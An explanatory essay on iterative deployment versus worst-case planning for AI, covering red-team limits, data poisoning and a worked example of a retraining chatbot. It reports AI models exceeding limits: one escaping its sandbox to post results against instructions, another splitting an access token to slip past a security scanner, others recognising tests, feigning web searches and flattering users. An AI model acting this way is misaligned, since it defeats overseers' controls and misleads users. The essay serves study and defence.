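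OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019 and explained why in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Another group of OpenAI's partners showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse in practice. It admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

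Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but doubted that it deserved so much fanfare. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and would have to create them. GPT-2 is a limited example because anyone could download its weights, and OpenAI couldn't have taken those copies back even if it had cancelled the next release.

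In a statement quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI later argued that gradual progress is good for safety because it lets society adapt to AI, while real use reveals threats and guides research on the next safeguards.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, is OpenAI's most detailed recent case. It describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group of employees used under monitoring. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the task's public rules called for submitting them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

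In another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when it ran its program, so the scanner never saw the whole token. A monitor that checked each action separately could easily have missed this.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. One was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine if it hadn't timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck.

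### What testing finds and misses

Red teams can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, which a fixed set of questions can't do. But the risk may still be high even if a red team finds nothing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a red team's results depend on its members, their instructions, how many rounds of attacks they make and which tools the model can use. Researchers have also questioned whether two red teams would reliably get the same results.

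In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well tests predict a model's later behaviour. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real conversations.

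They compared this method with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, these prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time. The prompts can still show that a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will.

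Forecasts based on replayed conversations were also sometimes wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The researchers predicted that this would happen 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test setup and the live product. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

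Models can also recognise most tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it identified 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional tests and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with the public. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem because real users wrote them.

Rare disasters are harder to find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The conversations also come from ordinary traffic, so they are poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The method is therefore much better at predicting everyday faults than worst-case misuse.

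These results partly support OpenAI's view. The most accurate forecasts came from records of how people had used earlier models, which a developer can collect only after releasing something. But supporters of planning can reply that they never asked for exact forecasts. OpenAI didn't know which flaw in the sandbox its long-running model would find, but it had foreseen that a model might try to get out, since that is a main reason for having a sandbox. OpenAI also planned to start with a few employees, a monitor and a way to stop the model, and that plan worked against failures that nobody had listed.

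Some failures that look unpredictable were known before release. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users despite its expert testers' doubts, and more public testing wouldn't have changed that decision.

### Did OpenAI's pauses abandon iterative deployment?

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were mostly consistent with iterative deployment, which the company describes as including the ability to pause or roll back. It restored access to the long-running model only after adding safeguards. In August and September it also stopped work on its most capable models and resumed after strengthening its controls. A company that never paused would be releasing models in steps without using what it learned from them.

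The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with iterative deployment, which limits the damage from early failures by starting with few users and little access. The models that broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, had no users yet and had not reached even the first stage of release.

OpenAI's decision to train frontier models offline goes further than a pause. It is a precaution because it restricts future models based on what they might do on live websites, before they have done anything wrong. OpenAI still gives its own employees access to a model before the public, so it now combines precaution with staged release.

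### Does planning cost more than it saves?

Caution can harm people by delaying something useful. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) gives the example of new medicines. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. The victims of a bad drug are usually easier to identify than the people an earlier approval would have saved, so regulators may give the second group too little weight.

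Software has a similar history. The US government once restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them, for fear that criminals would use it. It also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and government decisions later undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026).

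Safeguards also block legitimate requests. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. In their example, DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator, refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. But a user could get around its ban on violent images by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

Anderljung and Hazell propose judging a restriction by two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

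value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

The targetedness ratio measures how well the restriction separates the two:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (effect on each misuse caught ÷ effect on each legitimate use caught)

If the product of the two ratios is greater than 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. If a chatbot gets one harmful request for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and a harmful request does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, the value ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 18, so the product is 1.8 and the filter is worth having. If it blocked 10% of the legitimate requests, the product would fall to 0.9 and the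 filter would do more harm than good.

Real tools can be much less precise. An OpenAI program for detecting AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of about 2.9. Blocking everything this program flagged would be worthwhile only if the harm from misuse were more than about a third of the benefit from legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell offer the ratios as a way of thinking and don't provide measured values for a whole product. The value of refused requests is especially hard to measure, because a developer rarely learns what the user would have done with the answer.

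Planning may also cost small laboratories more in proportion to their budgets. A $2 million safety assessment would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion project but 40% to that of a $5 million one. Outside researchers can also lose access to models. Anderljung and Hazell warn that keeping frontier models from academics for fear of misuse would make it harder for society to understand what those models can do. Kapoor and Narayanan write that a government serious about stopping the spread of powerful AI would have to restrict models with freely available weights and might end up controlling which research people could share.

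Small laboratories also lack the private conversations that OpenAI's forecasts relied on. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of chats that users had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This result is useful for researchers with little money, but WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations and may work less well for other companies' models.

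Supporters of planning can answer much of this by pointing out that most of the costs come from restrictions, not from working out what could go wrong. Filtering data and isolating training are expensive, but a developer can write a threat model and then decide that neither is worth doing. Under a rule that compares the cost of planning with the loss it prevents, a small laboratory would also not need elaborate planning for a harmless system, though it would for one that could do serious damage.

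Some restrictions also make a technology more useful. Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it, and far fewer people would then rely on email. Anderljung and Hazell therefore support restricting what AI can do, or who can use it, when the possible harm is large, later measures aren't enough and the restriction is well targeted.

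For supporters of worst-case planning, the clearest case is a drug-discovery program that two researchers altered in 2021 to search for poisons. Running on an ordinary laptop, it produced more than 40,000 candidates within hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A developer could keep such a program on its own servers, block highly toxic results and let approved scientists apply for access. Most drug researchers would lose little from these limits, and waiting for an attack before imposing them would be reckless.

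### Are worst cases a poor guide to policy?

Sunstein objects that every option has a worst case, including doing nothing. A rule against taking any serious risk therefore forbids all of them. One of his examples is a proposal to lower the US limit on arsenic in drinking water, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, leaving the limit alone could have caused more than 100 deaths a year, but the stricter limit might have prevented as few as six.

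The stricter arsenic limit had a worst case too. Spending on regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On one estimate, every $7 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, so the arsenic rule might have caused nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse that estimate, but he uses it to argue that someone who looks only at arsenic will overlook the health risk from the rule's cost.

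Planning for the worst case doesn't settle what an AI developer should do when either option could cause harm. For example, a company that excludes anonymous forum posts from its training data avoids some data poisoning, but its model may then know less about rare illnesses that patients discuss mainly on forums. The model could give bad medical advice whether the company includes the posts or excludes them.

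Sunstein criticizes a strong form of precaution, which demands regulation whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He accepts the weaker idea that officials may act against a serious threat before they are certain of it. A developer who considers only plausible misuse and compares the cost of each safeguard with its benefit is closer to the weaker version.

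The question is harder when nobody can estimate the probabilities. The maximin rule says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) calls this generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, because it can sacrifice very large benefits, but accepts that it may make sense when the probabilities are unknown and the worst outcome is dreadful.

*Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defence of the rule. Suppose one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, while another will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, the second option seems wiser. Following John Rawls, Gardiner sets three conditions for reasoning this way: the probabilities are unknown, the bad outcome is unacceptable, and you care little about what you give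 up by choosing the safer option. The threat must also be realistic.

For developers, the most useful condition for applying the maximin rule is that they would give up little by following it. Keeping an agent away from real payment systems for its first month of learning meets this condition and may prevent serious losses. Developers would give up a great deal by forgoing public web text, so the rule doesn't apply there, however frightening the worst case is.

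An article in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, applies maximin to AI more broadly. It argues that when a new technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, governments can be right to regulate before they can measure the costs and benefits. This is a fair answer to people who would wait for exact numbers, but it is less persuasive against Sunstein, who asks what happens when the regulation could also cause great harm or block great benefits.

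Some decisions don't require exact probabilities. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost, so the rule is worthwhile. Developers can use the same test for cheap safeguards, but it doesn't help when the lowest possible benefit is below the cost.

### Resilience and its limits

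Narayanan and Kapoor would put less effort into restricting AI and more into resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that advance analysis doesn't work well because risks are too hard to identify before deployment. They also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI disaster, since there are no similar past events to base them on.

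Narayanan and Kapoor support training models to refuse harmful requests, but think the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords, illustrates their argument. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's. Blocking such requests would hurt honest users, and criminals could find another tool. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against phishing whether or not AI wrote the message.

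Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience has not prevented painful transitions. In the early days of internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

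Resilience also requires work before anything goes wrong, and Sunstein suggests it could count as a precaution. A company that backs up its systems and practises restoring them is planning for a bad outcome without predicting its cause. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to direct effort.

Outside defences are weaker against data poisoning than against phishing. A bank can check a suspicious payment, but usually only the developer can inspect the training data of the assistant that requested it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that a faulty system would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. That is reasonable for an error-prone system, but a backdoored model may do every minor job well until its trigger appears.

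Iterative deployment and resilience both depend on learning from failures. This works well if someone notices the failure soon, it does little harm, and the developer can undo it. The earlier cases vary considerably on all three.

| Failure | Did anyone notice quickly? | How much harm did it do? | Could the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's tweets | Yes, within hours | Public insults and hate speech | Only partly: Microsoft deleted tweets, but screenshots remained |
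| GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, within days | Unclear, because it encouraged impulsive actions | Yes, for the model, by restoring the earlier version |
| The long-running model's submission to GitHub | Yes | Apparently little | No: others had already copied the method |
| Claude's false police tip | No: Anthropic took two months to find and report it | Little, because police treated it as spam | No |
| A backdoor with a rare trigger | Probably not before someone used it | It depends on what the attacker planted | Only after finding it |

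The GitHub case shows how quickly a small failure can become permanent. OpenAI soon closed the submission, which contained a faster way to train a small language model, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The method was harmless and even useful, but if the submission had contained a stolen password or a dangerous recipe, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

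### What the two sides still disagree about

The two positions overlap when stated carefully. Supporters of planning want developers to identify the serious kinds of misuse for each learning route and, where damage would be hard to undo, to set limits before learning starts. Supporters of iterative deployment want a small, monitored first release and a reliable way to stop it. Both can accept red teaming and acknowledge that some failures will surprise everyone.

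Cautious developers and supporters of iterative deployment disagree about what to do when a severe outcome is plausible but nobody can say how likely it is. A cautious developer would not let a system learn from the open internet until there was good evidence that the safeguards worked. A supporter of iterative deployment would allow a little of this learning sooner, because much of that evidence comes from use. The case for waiting is stronger when the first failure could be permanent and weaker when waiting would deprive many people of something valuable.

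They also disagree about whether early failures will stay small. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to test systems on minor jobs before trusting them with major ones. OpenAI defends learning from use but warns that undetected failures may have greater consequences as models do longer and more complex tasks. If that happens, even a limited first release will need stronger safeguards than it does now.

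Finally, they disagree about how much one developer's caution achieves. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones, so withholding a dangerous ability may only delay its misuse. This is a serious objection to relying on restrictions alone, but a much weaker one to precautions for a system's own training data, because a careful developer can keep a backdoor out of its model even if its rivals do nothing.

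## What does responsible practice look like?

Responsible practice mostly means knowing who can influence what a system learns and being able to undo the result. The eight steps below combine early planning with small, monitored releases, so people on both sides of the dispute could accept most of them. Published guidance covers many of these steps, but it is spread over several documents and much of it is voluntary.

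A hypothetical public chatbot that answers questions about home repairs can illustrate the steps. Its developer retrains it every Monday on users' recent conversations.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| List who can write into each learning route | An attack through a route that nobody had considered | A dated list of routes, with who can add material and how much |
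| Write the threat model and misuse cases | Overlooking a particular kind of attack, as Microsoft did with Tay | The written cases and the result of trying each one |
| Decide what the system may never learn from | Training on private messages without proper consent, as Scatter Lab did | The exclusion rules and a count of what each one removed |
| Hold new material apart until it passes checks | Hostile examples changing the model within hours | A log of each item's source, date and checks |
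| Test each candidate update against the current version | An update that improves one skill and damages another | Both versions' answers to the same questions, with the pass marks |
| Release to a limited group | A fault reaching every user at once | Who received the update, when, and what they reported |
| Watch for warning signs chosen in advance | Good average scores outweighing a specific concern, as with GPT-4o | The dated thresholds and every alert |
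| Roll back and disclose | A bad update staying live, or coming back at the next retraining | Earlier versions of the model and data, and a timeline of the incident |

### Who might attack, and how?

Anyone who opens a free account can write into the repair chatbot's training data. So can the developer's staff and contractors. The owners of any web pages the chatbot fetches while answering can too, because those pages become part of the conversations.

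Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, which gives developers a useful checklist. An attacker may control some of the training data, send queries to the model, alter pages or documents that the model reads while running, or change the model itself, for example through a public fine-tuning service. An ordinary chatbot user can only send queries, but if the model is retrained on those queries every week, the user also controls some of the training data.

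The threat model also includes what these people might want. A company that makes a worthless sealant might want the chatbot to recommend it, and a vandal might want it to tell people to work on live wiring. A misuse case turns each goal into a scenario a tester can try, such as "A seller opens 200 accounts and praises the sealant in every conversation, and a week later the chatbot recommends it to strangers."

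Campos and colleagues recommend two techniques from nuclear power and aviation for finding such cases. An event tree starts with one event, such as the seller opening the accounts, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Working backwards from dangerous wiring advice would also reveal causes that involve no attacker, such as honest users passing on a bad habit.

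### Which misuse is likely?

A developer can't give every misuse case the same attention. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) propose judging the likelihood of misuse in three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. They were considering the misuse of finished general-purpose models, for example to write propaganda, but a developer can apply the same stages to a way that a system learns from the open internet.

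At the plausibility stage, the developer tests whether the misuse can work. The repair chatbot's developer could add 200 hostile conversations to a private copy of the training data, retrain, and see whether the model ever recommends the sealant. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, so that an attack that narrowly fails still counts as plausible if an attacker could make it succeed with a little more work.

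At the performance stage, the developer measures how well the misuse works and compares it with the attacker's other options. If 200 new accounts a week get the sealant mentioned in only 2% of relevant answers, the seller may do better to buy advertisements.

A threat can look larger than it is if nobody compares the AI system with existing tools. In one exercise that Goldstein and Sastry describe, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result drew policymakers' attention, but nobody had checked whether the chatbot was more helpful than an ordinary search engine. Later studies that made such comparisons found a less clear-cut threat.

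The observed-use stage begins once the system is public. The developer looks for real cases through its own monitoring, journalists' investigations and databases of past incidents, and records what people did, who they were and how often it happened. Forecasts of how people will misuse a technology can be badly wrong. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide their activities.

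Each stage can also give false comfort. A failed attack may only mean that the testers missed the right method, and Goldstein and Sastry say it is hard to know when a team has tried enough. Monitoring mostly finds attackers who hide badly. If a type of misuse seems unlikely, a developer should therefore test for it later but still keep cheap protections against it.

### Keeping material out, or holding it back

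Developers should keep some material out of training entirely. For the repair chatbot, this might include personal details, conversations from users who haven't agreed to training, and anything users say about gas or live wiring. The developer could take advice on gas and wiring only from vetted manuals. Excluding what users say on these subjects protects against false advice even when it looks sensible.

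Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, that developers should sort users' messages into acceptable and unacceptable ones before a model learns from them. They blame Tay's failure on the lack of such a filter. That explanation is doubtful for the tweets that users dictated, but the advice is sound for a chatbot that actually retrains on conversations.

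The developer can hold everything else in a separate store for two weeks before using it. The delay makes the chatbot slower to learn about new products, but it gives staff time to find fake accounts and discard their conversations.

Attackers have exploited systems that learn from new material without enough checking. Vassilev and colleagues describe people sending millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through. In another case, people submitted slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and caused it to misclassify that family.

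The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends keeping records of training data in a digitally signed log that staff can add to but not rewrite. If the log's certificate fails a check at the start of a training run, it advises the developer to stop the run and audit the data.

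A signed log helps to show that nobody has altered a conversation since it arrived, but not that the conversation was honest. The log is most valuable after an attack, when developers can use it to trace a bad answer back to the examples that caused it. This technique is called poison forensics.

### What a limit on each account achieves

Suppose the repair chatbot has 50,000 honest users, who each contribute 18 conversations a week. The seller has 200 accounts and can submit 500 conversations from each. The developer is considering a weekly limit on how many conversations it uses from each account.

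| Weekly limit per account | Seller's examples | Honest examples | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 200 | 50,000 | 0.4% |

A limit of one example per account cuts the seller's contribution from 100,000 examples to 200. The seller would need another 99,800 accounts to contribute 100,000 again. The limit is easy to enforce and doesn't require anyone to recognise a hostile conversation. Its main drawback is that the developer loses about 94% of the honest examples.

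Raising the limit from one to five leaves the seller's share unchanged but multiplies the number of hostile examples by five. This matters because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents affected their attacks much more than the percentage did. A developer who looked only at percentages would see no reason to choose the lower limit.

Even 200 examples may be enough, because Souly et al. and Hillel et al. each changed models with a few hundred bad examples or fewer. Neither group tested a chatbot like this one, so their results don't show that the seller would succeed. They are still a good reason not to treat 200 examples as harmless.

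A weekly limit also resets every Monday. If the developer keeps old conversations in the training set, the seller will have contributed 1,000 examples after five weeks. A lifetime limit would prevent this until the seller opened more accounts.

The limit also makes the remaining hostile examples harder to find. If staff read 1,000 random conversations without an effective limit in place, they would see about 100 of the seller's and would probably notice all the praise for one sealant. With a limit of one, they would see about four. Vassilev and colleagues note the same problem with cleaning training data, which works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

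The developer therefore needs other checks. It could treat accounts that share a payment card as one account, or look for products that suddenly become popular among new users. For web-crawled data, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many sites. That would be risky here, because 200 fake accounts can create the appearance of agreement.

They also suggest adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, though this barely helped in one of the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

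### Testing and releasing an update

Each Monday the developer asks the current chatbot and the new candidate the same questions, some about ordinary repairs and others drawn from the misuse cases. The developer decides beforehand which results would rule out a candidate, such as recommending one brand of sealant at least two percentage points more often than the current version does.

An attacker could evade this test by moving slowly. If the seller raised the chatbot's rate of recommending the sealant by one percentage point a week, every candidate would pass, but after 20 weeks the rate would be 20 points higher. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the trend.

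The NSA and its partners advise that a sudden change in a system's behaviour is more likely to come from an attack, while a gradual one is more likely to come from drift, the normal change in incoming data over time. This is a reasonable first guess, but a patient attacker can imitate drift. A backdoor with a rare trigger may cause no visible change at all, so tests give evidence only about the kinds of behaviour they cover.

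A candidate that passes could go to staff first and then to 1% of users for two days. Rivas and colleagues think Tay might have done better on a site with stricter moderation than Twitter, such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. A friendly audience limits the damage from a fault but is less likely to reveal what hostile users will do, so the developer should have a red team attack the candidate first.

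Before the limited release, the developer writes down what would end it. Examples might be two confirmed cases of dangerous wiring advice or a doubling of complaints about product recommendations. Someone also needs the authority to act when these things happen. Campos and colleagues recommend making one person responsible for each risk and having independent auditors who can challenge management's decisions.

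### Rolling back the data as well as the model

Restoring last week's chatbot may take only minutes, but the seller's conversations will still be in the stored training data. Unless the developer removes them, the next retraining could teach the chatbot to recommend the sealant again. Last week's version may also have learned from the seller. If the seller began five weeks ago, the developer has to restore a version from before then or retrain without the seller's conversations.

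A useful public account of the incident gives the dates, the cause, the number of people affected and how it was fixed. Microsoft never explained exactly what it had overlooked with Tay, which is partly why people still disagree about whether Tay learned anything. The repair chatbot's developer could reasonably keep details of the attack private until it had fixed the vulnerability. But it should warn users immediately if the chatbot gave dangerous advice, because some of them may be about to follow it.

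### What does published guidance cover?

| Guidance | Steps it covers best | Main gap for a chatbot that keeps learning | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues | Listing attackers' access, threat models, checking data | No acceptable level of risk | No |
| Data security guidance, by the NSA, CISA and partners | Choosing sources, keeping records, checking data, testing after each change | Little on limited releases or public disclosure | No |
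| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Setting risk levels in advance, reporting on models | Its safety rules concern severe risks from the most capable models | Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are law |
| OpenAI's framework | Threat models, tests, monitoring, incident response | No procedure for screening users' conversations | California law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework |

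NIST's taxonomy lists attacks and defences but has no legal force. A developer can use it to find threats to test for, but has to decide separately when an update is safe enough to release.

The data security guidance comes closest to covering the repair chatbot's weekly routine. The NSA and its partners want developers to retest a model whenever new data or user feedback enters it, and to clean the data before any training that changes the weights. They wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance also gives no precise method for filtering web-scale data, and describes such filtering as "a best-effort endeavor".

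The EU code has more legal weight because companies can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet those requirements another way. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't yet reached, so the company knows in advance what would count as a more dangerous model.

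California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large frontier developers to write and publish a safety framework. Each company chooses much of the content, but it must comply with what it publishes.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May in response to both the Californian law and the EU code. It also still uses an older set of internal rules. The framework covers severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. OpenAI tests models against thresholds set beforehand, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it couldn't rule that out.

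OpenAI's framework also requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. Any developer would do well to keep such a record. For example, the repair chatbot's developer might write that its safety case assumes no more than 50 new accounts a day, and reopen the case if 500 appear.

The schedule for updating reports under the EU rules is less suited to a chatbot that changes weekly. OpenAI updates a model's report if further training materially changes its capabilities, or if something else seriously weakens the case for accepting its risks. Otherwise, it decides every six months whether the report needs updating. The repair chatbot would go through about 26 versions in that time, and many small changes could add up without any one seeming material.

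Other developers' frameworks also focus on severe misuse of a finished model. METR compared 12 companies' policies in December 2025 and found that the most common threat models were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. METR didn't list poisoning of a developer's own training data as a threat model. All 12 policies described safeguards for deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

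Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR examined. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). For now, a developer whose system learns from the public would do best to combine the NSA's advice on data with the companies' methods for deciding when to stop.

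### How much effort does a system need?

How much effort developers put into planning for misuse should depend on how open the learning route is, how fast the system learns, what it can do and how easily they can reverse the results. The table compares two invented systems at opposite ends of the range.

| | Small research bot | Frontier agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence it | 30 invited students | Anyone with an account or a web page |
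| How fast it learns | Once a month | Several times a day |
| What it can do | Reply in a closed forum | Run code, send messages and spend money |
| What the developer can reverse | Almost everything, by deleting the model and its replies | The weights, but not messages or payments |

One researcher could complete all eight steps for the small bot in a few days. If each student wrote 20 messages a month, reading all 600 at 30 seconds each would take five hours. The threat model might fit on a page, and the limited group already exists.

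Nobody could read everything that a frontier agent learns from. Its developer would need automated checks, outside red teams and people who can stop a release at any hour. The developer would also need safeguards during training, such as keeping the model offline, and a firm limit on what the agent may do without a person's approval.

Developers should decide how much protection a system needs mainly by what it can do and how easily its actions can be reversed, because these largely determine how bad the first failure can be. Letting anyone supply the data it learns from makes an attack more likely, and fast learning leaves less time to notice one. A bot that learns quickly from anyone but only suggests film titles needs less protection than a system that learns slowly from restricted sources but controls a hospital's medicine orders.

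A developer can also make the system less risky instead of adding more checks. The frontier agent's developer could train it weekly rather than several times a day, or require approval for payments. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted part of the application and limiting the damage its output can do. This works even against a backdoor that no test has found.

A small project can inherit a large developer's mistakes, because most research bots use a model that someone else trained, possibly on poisoned data. The NSA and its partners recommend asking the supplier to certify that the model is free of known compromised data. This certificate is worth having, but it can't cover poisoned data that the supplier hasn't discovered.

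They also advise organisations that can't properly check web-crawled data not to use it. This is strict advice for a small laboratory, since large web collections are hard to check even for companies with far more staff. It is easier to follow for a narrow system like the repair chatbot, whose developer could further train an existing model on a few hundred vetted manuals.

### Which steps can outsiders check?

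Outsiders can test the repair chatbot without the developer's help. A consumer group could ask it the same 500 questions before and after each Monday's update and publish the differences. The group couldn't test versions the developer rejected, so it would learn little about how well the internal tests work.

Outsiders can also test whether conversations reach the training data. Researchers already plant distinctive made-up examples, called canaries, to measure how much a model memorizes. A tester could tell the chatbot from several accounts that a "brindle wrench" loosens rusted bolts, then ask about it from a new account a few weeks later. If the chatbot repeated the claim, users' claims would probably be getting into training or shared memory without much checking. Failure to repeat it wouldn't rule this out, because the phrase might have been too rare for the model to learn.

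Outsiders can't see the threat model, the holding period or the warning thresholds unless the developer publishes them or allows an inspection. An auditor with access to the signed log could confirm that the conversations staff approved on Friday were the ones used on Monday, but would still have to trust that the log was complete.

Who runs the red team affects how far outsiders can trust its findings. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a company's employees know its models best but may play down risks if they think the company wants to release a product. Outside contractors bring other expertise, but they often must sign confidentiality agreements that could discourage them from speaking publicly. A government institute or other third party could oversee the testing instead, which would make the results more credible if it had enough staff and access.

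Disclosure is the hardest step to verify, because outsiders can't easily tell what a company has left out. California's law helps with the most serious cases by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents. But a chatbot recommending a worthless sealant for a month would almost certainly not count as one, so its users would depend on the developer to tell them.
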